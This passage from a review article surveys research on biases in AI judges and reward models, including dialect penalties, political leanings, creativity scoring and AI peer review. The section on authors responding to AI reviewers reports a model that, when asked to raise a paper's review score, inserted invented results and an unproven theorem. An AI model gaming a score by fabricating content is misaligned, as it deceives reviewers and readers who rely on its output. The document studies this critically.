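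The theorem concerns differences in what groups want from the same prompt. If a user asks for a short review, a single reward model can learn to favour short reviews for that prompt and long ones for other prompts. The result is therefore most worrying for preferences that people don't state, perhaps because they don't expect the model to do anything else.

### Do trained models match people less well?

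Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with people's, before and after fine-tuning. The questions came from a personality test and from opinion surveys in the United States, Japan and Germany. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the model's answers were further from the human distribution after fine-tuning. For Gemma 7B and the American answers, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. These models are old. Some had only supervised fine-tuning, so the results can't show how much of the change came from rewards.

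Working with real survey answers, Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can also bring the variety of a model's answers closer to the human level. A model can match a population's variety without matching its mix of views. If 70% of people choose one answer and 30% choose the other, two randomly chosen answers match 58% of the time, and the same is true for a model with those percentages reversed. But the researchers also prove that as a model's whole distribution of answers approaches the population's, its variety must too, so imitating a representative sample is a sound way to pursue both.

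Multiple-choice tests can also miss a change in the form of answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports a suggestion that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism because long replies often include several perspectives. Suppose a base model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, and the trained model always sets out both cases. The replies no longer vary in this way, but each user sees more views. A survey that forces the model to pick one option would record only the loss of variety. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a better scheme, sorting replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

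### Whose opinions earn higher rewards

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted the rewards for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models matched people much better than others, but when the groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the order tended to be the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were very consistent for income groups (0.91) but almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

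This last result may be weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because rewards have no natural scale. If two answers differ in reward by 0.1, the conversion gives them 52% and 48%. A reward model with small gaps will therefore look most like the most evenly divided group, whatever that group believes. Comparing each group with an even split would show how much of the ranking this explains. Elle also tried prompting the reward models to adopt a group's perspective and found no evidence that this overcame their biases, which is discouraging for efforts to steer them.

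*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence about where such preferences come from. The study had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, had ranked "Freedom" and "Love" first, respectively.

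Before any preference training, the Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. To see whether preference data would remove it, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two families close together. Even then, reward models built on Qwen differed from both.

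Single-word answers are an artificial test, but the finding matters because developers often treat the base model as a technical choice. If a company kept the same raters but switched from Gemma to Llama, its reward model could favour different values.

### Political balance

AI judges can all place the political centre somewhere different from where people do. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chosen because their own answers covered the range of leanings among the models tested. On average, the judges scored a left-leaning reply at +50.1, a right-leaning one at −62.3 and a balanced one at +15.5. They agreed closely, so comparing their scores would not have revealed a shared lean.

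With only one balanced reply, it's hard to tell whether the judges misplaced it or it really leaned left. Asking people from several parties to rate the same reply would help. If the judges were wrong, a developer who rewarded replies for scoring near zero would push the model to the right of true balance, even though other studies have mostly found that models lean left.

A model's political leaning also depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss political questionnaire, with their votes on real Swiss referenda. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP, on the referenda. Two models voted "no" on 83% to 94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals.

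Barmettler calls this pattern aversion to change. These were the models' own votes, not scores they gave to other answers, but a judge with the same tendency would mark down good arguments for reform from both left and right. A test for left-right bias would miss this because the two penalties would cancel out.

### Language and dialect

Some of the clearest evidence of bias concerns the language of the answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges that choose between two answers. The judges were more accurate in European languages than in Asian and African ones, especially on cultural and social subjects. When the two answers were in different languages, most judges preferred the English one whether or not it was correct. Perplexity did not fully explain the bias, so correcting only for familiar wording would probably leave some of it.

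Reward models can favour other languages too. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a reward model built on Qwen scored answers most consistently when the prompts were in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma favoured English. The paper attributes this to the main language of each model's pretraining data, which is plausible and fits the results on agency and communion.

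Cultural differences also affect judgments of images. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared AI judges that can read images with human annotators from several cultures, and the judges' average ratings were similar to those of the American annotators.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers translated 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from mainstream English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had helped to validate. All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better answer after translation, by 4 percentage points on average. The models also gave the translated answers lower rewards than the originals, with moderate to large effect sizes (0.44 to 1.03).

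The penalty was much less clear on text that people had written. Across 2,365 pairs, nine reward models scored African American Language higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no reliable difference. Part of the large penalty on machine-translated text may therefore be for awkward translation, since the translation method had scored only 3 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier study. But most of the human-written texts came from Twitter and had no prompts, so they are unlike the answers that reward models usually score. A fairer test would use answers that speakers of the dialect had written to ordinary requests.

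All 17 reward models also scored replies in mainstream English higher when the prompt had been translated into African American Language. This isn't clearly wrong, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less if it used the dialect than if it used standard English. Users may differ in whether they want replies in their own dialect, so a fixed preference for either variety would serve some of them badly.

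Dialect can also affect how models judge the person writing. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured which positive and negative adjectives ten models associated with speakers in situations involving housing. All ten penalised African American English and Nigerian Pidgin relative to standard American English, and they associated the two dialects with different stereotypes. Pairwise judging could make this bias worse, as the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) indicates.

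### Feedback from written principles

Developers can try to control which values a judge applies by writing them down, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. In the original method, a model wrote an answer, criticised it using a written principle and then revised it. The developers fine-tuned the model on the revised answers. An AI judge then used the principles to choose the more harmless of two answers. The developers trained a reward model for reinforcement learning on these choices and on people's choices about helpfulness.

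Anthropic has trained Claude models with this approach since 2023. *Claude's new constitution* says that the company now uses a longer document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce many kinds of synthetic training data. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive ones, but it should still state facts plainly when the evidence is clear.

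OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version lists three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, says that on contested questions models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead of deciding for themselves what is good for society, because otherwise OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

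Rules about balance encourage Overton pluralism, and letting users customise a model encourages steerability. Neither makes a model's answers match a population's views, and a judge that applies the rules to one reply at a time couldn't check for that match.

Written principles also need interpretation. For example, almost all the AI judges in the Thai bar examination leaned toward the same reading of the marking regulation. "Balanced" is at least as open to interpretation as "acceptable reasoning". If the same model writes the training examples and judges the answers, a reading of the principle that it leaves out of the examples could also be missing from its judgments.

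Publishing the principles lets outsiders object to them. The critique in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* calls the release a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear what sources Anthropic's guidelines draw on and which take priority. It also asks how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers critically examining the company. Outsiders would find it much harder to raise such specific objections to a reward model trained on hundreds of thousands of unexplained choices.

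### The case for a single standard

Reproducing every view in proportion would sometimes be harmful. In one test question that Elle used, a Christian and a Muslim were both seen running from a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The question gives too little information to tell, so the right answer is that we don't know. If 30% of a population blamed the Muslim, a model that matched the population would do the same in 30% of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers, which means applying a common standard before matching.

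A common standard can also protect people who write in a minority dialect. Mire and colleagues describe a reward model that scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When they translated the prompt and answers into African American Language, it scored the answer that gave away the PIN higher. Applying the same privacy rule to everyone would correct this.

Some splits should not be preserved because raters disagree about a fact. Suppose 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a difficult medical question and 40% pick a wrong one. The equation that turned a 60% preference for compulsory voting into 98% would also make the model answer this question correctly 98% of the time. Preference collapse is therefore helpful when the minority has made a mistake, even though it is harmful when raters differ in their values. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so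 the developer needs other evidence to distinguish them.

Agreement alone isn't enough evidence that an answer is correct. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. Under the second condition, a widespread misconception could count as correct. For factual questions, a judge that checks sources would be safer than one that relies on majority agreement.

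Human raters aren't neutral either. Mire and colleagues note that developers reveal little about who produced most preference datasets. If 20% of users hold a view but only 5% of raters do, a model that matched the raters would express it only a quarter as often as users do. A written standard could, in principle, protect that view better than the raters would.

But a standard against harm may not be politically neutral. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligned models are bound to lean left. Barmettler's referendum results suggest "inevitable" is too strong, at least for votes on specific policies. Even so, people who disagree about what counts as harm will also disagree about whether a rule against it is fair.

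The arguments for a single standard are strongest for facts, privacy and serious harm. They are much weaker for many of the preferences that researchers have found in reward models. For example, always ranking "freedom" above "love" as the greatest thing ever doesn't protect anyone or correct a mistake.

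## How judges score original work and what follows for novelty

An original story or research idea is unlike most of the text an AI judge learned from, so typicality bias could lower its score. Researchers need people's opinions of the same work to tell whether a low score is biased or deserved.

### Stories by people and by language models

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human and AI ratings of 200 short stories. Reddit users wrote 100 of them in response to prompts on a writing forum. Five recent language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other 100 from different prompts on the same forum. A group of 115 people rated stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them. Llama 3.3 70B, the AI judge, scored every story on the same qualities,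 one at a time. The table shows the average scores for five of the qualities.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

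People's ratings of the two sets differed reliably on only two of the eleven qualities. They found the AI stories more elaborate and more authentic. The AI judge, Llama, rated the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every one of them a 5 for originality. Llama had written none of the stories, so it wasn't favouring its own writing, but it may favour the style that chatbots share.

Those originality scores would be useless as a training reward, because a judge that gives every AI story a 5 leaves no differences to learn from. But if some answers read more like the Reddit stories, the judge would tend to score them lower, and training would push the model away from that style.

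People who rated a story as creative also tended to rate it as novel, original and surprising, but the judge's creativity scores were most closely linked to elaboration and had no link to surprise. On the human stories, the rank correlation between the judge's surprise scores and people's was 0.01, so the judge's scores did not predict whether readers would be surprised.

Noise in the human ratings explains some of this mismatch. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings, so if two people's ratings of the same story correlated at 0.3, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only about 0.70 with the average ratings. That limit can't explain a correlation of almost zero, unless people hardly agree about surprise. Most of the raters were also native speakers of Italian, who could read the human stories in a translation by Gemini. The translation may have removed some of what was distinctive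 in those stories and made the two sets seem more alike.

Tutone and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. The judge's ratings for originality and novelty fell moderately as the text became less predictable to it. One would expect a measure of originality to rise instead, and the fall fits typicality bias. However, mixing the two sets of stories could produce part of the pattern. If AI stories are both more predictable and higher-scoring, originality scores will fall with perplexity across all 200 stories even if predictability makes no difference within either set. Among the AI stories alone, perplexity and the judge's scores had a very weak positive correlation. People also mildly preferred predictable stories, with a correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and their ratings for effectiveness.

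### Rare wording is usually not creative

A judge that marks down unpredictable wording will often be right. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely and rate individual phrases. A phrase counted as creative if it was original, made sense by itself and fitted its context. The human-written passages came from the *New Yorker*, and language models wrote the others.

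Rarer phrases were more likely to count as creative, with the odds roughly doubling for each standard deviation of rarity. Even so, about 91% of the ratings for the rarest quarter of phrases did not count as creative. In one passage by GPT-5, a character said her blessings in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is rare, but a writer thought it didn't work in context. By contrast, "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses only common words, and a writer praised it for showing a couple's emotional distance. A reward for rare wording would therefore produce a lot of unusual phrases that don't work in context.

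Saakyan and colleagues also found that AI judges can recognise some of what expert writers value. They gave GPT-5 a few examples and asked it to pick out original phrases. GPT-5 scored 41 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed phrases and false alarms, compared with 10 for random guessing. It was much worse at finding phrases that didn't fit their context, scoring 13.5, compared with 2.3 for guessing. When trained writers and language models imitated famous authors, GPT-5's count of original phrases helped predict which imitation experts preferred.

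This is good evidence that AI judges can recognize originality. The task may help explain why the results differ from those of Tutone and colleagues, because GPT-5 had to point to particular phrases, while Llama gave a whole story one score. GPT-5 is also a stronger model, and it was given examples. Testing both models on both tasks would show which difference matters.

The professional writers judged AI fiction more harshly than Tutone and colleagues' raters did. The odds of a phrase being judged creative were about half as high for GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 as for human writers, although each model supplied only five passages. The two results don't conflict, because *New Yorker* stories are a higher standard of comparison than Reddit posts.

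### What happens when the judge sees a label

The judges in these experiments were not told who wrote each text. When the prompt names the author, AI judges can become biased against AI writing. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many different styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version of each passage, and 556 people and 13 AI judges chose the version that better matched the intended style.

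| Labels on the two passages | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI judges choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. The effect persisted when Haverals and Martin replaced the names on the labels, Queneau and GPT-4, with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame alone can't explain it.

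The judges' explanations changed along with their choices. They praised the heavy phonetic spelling in the published translation of a Cockney dialect passage when it was correctly labeled, but one judge called the same text "caricatured" when it carried an AI label. In a larger experiment with 14 models as both writers and judges, swapping the labels changed which text the judge chose in 32.5% of cases. When judges argued about how well a text followed the rules of a style both before and after the swap, they used that argument to support the other text in 30% of cases, compared with only 13% for arguments about novelty.

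Newer models show a smaller effect in a different test. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score documents out of 10 and changed only the file name, for example to "Document_from_ChatGPT". On 90 AI-written texts, a chatbot's name lowered the score by 0.11 to 0.13 points compared with a person's name. On four documents Popov wrote, Claude gave slightly higher scores when the file name had a chatbot's name. A shift of this size could still change a forced choice between two texts of similar quality, so the two studies may be measuring the same tendency.

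In Popov's data, the writing itself affected scores more than the label did. With a neutral file name, Gemini scored texts by its own model family 0.55 points higher than expected and GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher, while Claude scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

Label bias is probably a minor problem in training. A judge that supplies rewards usually compares several answers from one model, so a label would apply to all of them and its effect would largely cancel out, like that of the judge's general severity. Popov found that the effect of a label varies between documents, so it could still change the order of answers with similar scores. The judge's preference between unlabelled texts is a more serious concern for novelty because it affects every comparison.

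### AI reviews of research papers

Peer review is a demanding test of whether judges can recognise new ideas, and AI already does a good deal of it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated.

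The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, then measured how similar reviews of different papers were. Similarity averaged 0.486 among the AI reviews and 0.467 among the others, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. Among reviews of similar length, the difference falls to 0.14 standard deviations and the 58% falls to 54%.

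The effect was far larger in a simulation in which Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers, always with the same instructions. The equivalent figures were 84% for Claude and over 99% for GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, while no stock phrase appeared in even 1% of the AI reviews that the conference received. Real reviewers probably use many different prompts and models, which would preserve some variety. A conference that ran one official AI reviewer would be closer to the simulation.

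Similar wording doesn't prove that reviewers have noticed the same things. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, therefore used a language model to list the separate problems that each review raises and to match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share three, the overlap is 3/6, or 50%. Average overlap rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027. A third review added an average of 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12, although reviews contained no less criticism than before.

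AI use explains at most part of this rise. When two reviews of the same paper were both flagged by a detector as AI-written or AI-edited, they overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected, or reviewers may have changed in other ways. To check whether AI style simply makes problems easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews without changing their content. Overlap rose by less than one point.

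Some overlap is welcome, because two careful reviewers should both notice a fatal flaw. The fall in the number of different problems raised is more worrying, because authors lose criticisms they would otherwise have received. But AI reviews can also raise points that people miss. Baumann and colleagues cite a trial at another conference, AAAI, in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including raising points nobody had considered before.

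### What the review scores can show

In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49, while AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was 0.14, so an AI score predicted a person's score about as well as another person's score did.

If AI and human reviewers were independent, noisy measures of the same quality, the correlation between them would be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The actual correlation was lower, which suggests that the agreement among AI reviewers comes partly from something human reviewers don't reward. The estimate is rough because it is based on 60 papers, and GPT-5.1 alone did reach 0.26.

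Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human or AI review scores better predict a paper's acceptance, using 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, with ties counting as half. The researchers treat the AI scores' weaker predictions as a practical drawback of relying on similar AI reviewers.

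Acceptance is a weak test, however, because the people who decide it read these same reviews. Suppose three people and one AI system review every paper, all four give random scores with the same spread, and the conference accepts the papers with the highest averages. The correlation with the overall average would be 0.87 for the human average and 0.50 for the AI score, so human scores would predict acceptance much better even though neither kind measured quality. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap did shrink, to 80% against 75%. A fairer test would use a separate panel that had not seen any of the reviews. The panel could also judge which papers were original, which acceptance doesn't show.

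### How authors might respond to AI reviewers

If AI reviewers reward a certain style, authors have a reason to adopt it. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers in full, along with its AI review, and asked it to revise the paper to earn a higher score. The model ran no new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper. The introductions and abstracts also became more alike, as their average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529.

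Only part of the gain came from style. The revisions contained many more words of caution and emphasis, but some also included invented results, and one added a theorem without a proof. Part of the gain therefore came from the reviewers' failure to detect fabrication. The papers may also have converged because one model rewrote all 60, which would probably make them more alike even without a judge. Having the model rewrite the papers without a review would separate its own effect from that of the reviewers' preferences.

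In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference where AI reviewers scored 100 real papers and AI-written papers on the same topics. The AI papers won 66% of the comparisons and the human papers 26%, even though the AI papers reported no real experiments. To save time, the researchers had the model predict its results. Human reviewers did not share the preference for AI papers.

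The AI reviewers also kept giving low scores to some human-written papers that discussed risks or fairness, even after several revisions, although people considered those papers valuable. A researcher who raised an unwelcome problem could therefore score lower than one who proposed a routine improvement. But human reviewers also judged papers to be better after revisions based on the AI reviews, so AI reviewers can give useful advice and still undervalue unconventional work.

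### When experts and an AI judge rank the same drafts

A good literature review requires a less obvious kind of originality, organising a field in a helpful way and identifying gaps that are easy to miss. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew. AI drafts won only 23% of the decisive matches against human ones. Human drafts ranked first of ten sources, both for overall usefulness and for the quality of their research suggestions.

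An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked the human drafts eighth of ten for usefulness, but its ranking of the nine AI systems was almost the same as the experts'. The rank correlation, calculated from the published ratings, is 0.97 for the AI systems alone and 0.64 with the human drafts included. A developer who tested this judge only on AI-written drafts would think it nearly perfect, because its failure appears only when the test includes a kind of writing that the AI systems don't produce.

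Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen with another AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. The two agreed on 74% of comparisons about research suggestions, while pairs of experts agreed on only 56%. This makes the experts' ranking for research suggestions less secure than their ranking for usefulness, on which they agreed 86% of the time. The AI judges' greater consistency may only reflect a shared preference for polished text. Showing the judge examples of experts' decisions on similar drafts brought its verdicts much closer to the experts', so the problem is at least partly correctable.

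### Do models trained on these scores become less original?

A direct test would have people rate the originality of a model's work before and after training on an AI judge's scores. Existing experiments measure other things. The comparison of Olmo 3's training stages, for example, measured how much stories differed from one another, not how original each one was.

Novelty benchmarks compare finished models, so they can't show which part of training caused the differences between them. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how far descriptions of alien creatures depart from the features of life on Earth. On average, language models departed further than human participants on every feature. That counts against any simple claim that trained models can't produce unusual ideas. But longer descriptions also score higher, and they are harder for people to write than for models. Science fiction in the training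 data could also raise the models' scores.

An answer can also depart from life on Earth without departing from other answers. If a model gave every alien three eyes, its creatures would all differ from humans but not from one another in that respect. NoveltyBench is better suited to detecting such repetition because it counts a model's distinct answers as well as scoring their quality. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), pairs of models brainstormed on four NoveltyBench tasks, including stories and haiku. Novelty was lower when the two models had similar internal representations. If the same holds for feedback, a judge that closely resembles the writing model may be a poor source of new ideas, though the experiment involved no judging or training.

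Developers have already trained models for creative writing on AI scores, with encouraging results by their own measures. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) trained a small model using an AI judge's score of 0 or 1 for each answer as the reward. The trained model's work was rated excellent 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the evaluation. The training improved what the evaluations measured, but a model could reach the same rate by writing one excellent kind of story every time.

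*Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) also used an AI judge, rewarding a model for connecting ideas. On a sample of stories, the judge's reward correlated at 0.78 with people's creativity ratings. That is far better than the agreement Tutone and colleagues found, and it suggests that a well-designed reward can capture much of what people mean by creativity. But the correlation may not hold after long training, because training favors the stories with the highest rewards, including those the judge overrates. Collecting new human ratings at several points during training would show whether the agreement lasts.

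An AI judge doesn't always penalise variety, either. In *Policy Split* (2026), a training method that keeps a model's output varied raised both the diversity of its wording and GPT-5's ratings of its originality. In *LLM Review* (2026), AI writers who discussed or debated their drafts as they revised them drifted toward the same phrases and themes. Writers who received only critiques, without seeing the other drafts, produced the most novel stories and received the highest scores from an AI judge. The study tested revision, not training, but it shows that AI criticism doesn't always make stories more alike.

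The argument that AI feedback reduces originality combines two separate findings. Some judges prefer AI-style text to human text that people rate as equally good, and training can magnify a small preference. Both findings have support, but the experiments that come closest to linking them point to gains on the judges' own measures and largely don't test how original people find a model's writing after training.

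### Tasks with an external check

Stories have no correct answer to compare them with. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) contrasts them with mathematics and programming, where automatic feedback makes reinforcement learning much easier. Automated tests can check code, and a proof checker can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules.

AI systems have produced clearly new work in these fields, including solutions to several major open mathematical problems in 2026. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof one day and had a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

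A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however ugly or unfamiliar. It can also pick out a rare valid proof from thousands of failures. If each attempt by a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a valid proof, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. An AI judge that preferred conventional arguments might rank a plausible but wrong proof above the valid one.

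Variety still matters when there is a checker, because the checker can only approve proofs that the model writes. If training made the unusual approach 100 times rarer, the same 5,000 attempts would have only about a 5% chance of producing a correct proof.

These proofs show that current training methods, which often include some AI feedback, don't prevent models from making discoveries. Showing whether the feedback helped or did harm would require a comparison with models trained without it. The proofs also don't show that an AI judge could have recognised the discoveries, because the checker determined whether the proofs were correct and mathematicians had decided long before that the problems were worth solving.

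Most research depends on judgments of that second kind, such as which question to ask, which definition to try and which result deserves attention. Lean can't evaluate these choices. If a laboratory used an AI judge to choose among a thousand possible projects, a preference for familiar ideas could remove the unusual ones before any formal checking took place.

The same preference can return when developers add a style score. If an AI judge gives a small clarity bonus only to proofs in a standard form, training could make equally valid but unusual proofs very rare, even though the checker accepts both kinds.

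## Ways to judge and train for a wider range of answers

A judge's preference for one of several good answers can take effect at several stages. Developers can counter it by changing the judge, the reward, the training data, or only the prompt given to the finished model.

### Judges that predict how people would split

If a judge gives the river metaphor a 4, the score doesn't show whether every reader would give it a 4 or half would give it a 3 and half a 5. A distributional judge predicts the share of people who would give each rating. Language models can do this without changes to their architecture, because they assign a probability to every possible rating before they write one. Without further training, though, they tend to put nearly all the probability on a few ratings.

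Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges to match human ratings by minimising this loss:

L = w × KL(p ‖ q) − (1 − w) × log q(m)

Here p is the distribution of human ratings for an item, q is the judge's distribution and m is the most common human rating. The first term is zero when p and q match. The second, which the researchers added to keep training stable, favours confidence in m. It also trains the judge to overstate m's share when people disagree, because the loss is lowest when q equals w × p plus an extra 1 − w on m. If people split 60–40 between two verdicts, the loss is lowest when the judge predicts 68–32 if w is 0.8, or 80–20 if w is 0.5.

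The human figures are rough too. Two of the four datasets had only five ratings per item, and if 60% of a population prefers the river, most of a random group of five will prefer the landlord 32% of the time. To keep the judge from learning this sampling error, Chen and colleagues altered the human distribution slightly before each update, choosing the alteration that the judge fitted worst. Their judges matched human distributions better than judges trained only on majority ratings. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) similarly reports that models trained on all the labels were less certain where people disagreed more.

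Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, left the judge's own parameters alone. Their method adds a correction to the list of numbers, h, that one layer of the judge produces:

h_new = h + V a(x)

V is a small set of directions, and a(x) gives how far to move along each one for answer x. A small add-on learns V and a(x) from individual human ratings. The researchers tested it on 14 sets of ratings, using a distance that is zero for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap.

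| Version of the judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | Average distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.565 |
| Best method that adjusts only the output probabilities | 0.377 |
| Correction inside the judge | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning, based on Chen and colleagues' method | 0.338 |

Adjusting the output probabilities produced most of the gain. Some of that gain may come from reducing overconfidence in general, without learning which answers people disagree about. But the internal correction also raised the correlation with average human ratings from 0.45 to 0.58, so it improved the ranking of answers. The method needs human ratings for each criterion, transfers poorly to new tasks, and does not work on commercial models whose internal numbers are inaccessible.

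Asking a judge to reason about disagreement is not a reliable way to capture it. In an example from *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), a model that found no slurs or profanity in a post typically predicted that every annotator would call it harmless.

### From a predicted split to a reward

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that some training methods take account of diverse preferences but still settle on one target answer. For example, predicting that preferences will split 60–40 between two answers changes nothing if the system then picks the more popular one.

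Some proposed reward models output more than a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that a standard reward model reflects disagreement between raters only as a smaller gap between two answers' scores. Researchers have therefore built models that output a variance as well as a mean. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) outputs a distribution that can have several peaks, and multiple peaks appeared more often where human raters were polarised.

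*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward with a collection of reward functions. For any two answers, the share of functions that prefer the first should equal the share of people who do. With ten functions, six would favour the river metaphor and four the landlord. A developer could train one model on each function and pick a model at random for each request. If each model wrote its function's favourite, the landlord metaphor would appear 40% of the time. The developer could also let users choose a model, or combine the different views in one reply. The method works without first sorting raters into demographic groups, but the developer has to train and store several reward functions, and perhaps several models.

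### Larger panels of judges

A panel of AI judges can miss the same readings that a single judge misses, because its members share many errors. In Kohli's tests, nine judges voting together correctly labeled 72.0% of the sentence pairs in one dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best judge alone. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a developer who has none. But five judges supplied 90% of the independent information that nine did, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Hossain and colleagues also found that changing the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

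A panel's votes could instead be used to estimate how people would split. In Kohli's data, however, disagreement among the AI judges correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (rank correlation of 0.30).

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how much averaging helps. Three people had rated each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The researchers compared one person's ratings, and those of five AI judges, with the average of the other two people's ratings. The table shows their results converted to correlations, and its fourth column gives their projection for an unlimited number of similar judges.

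| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
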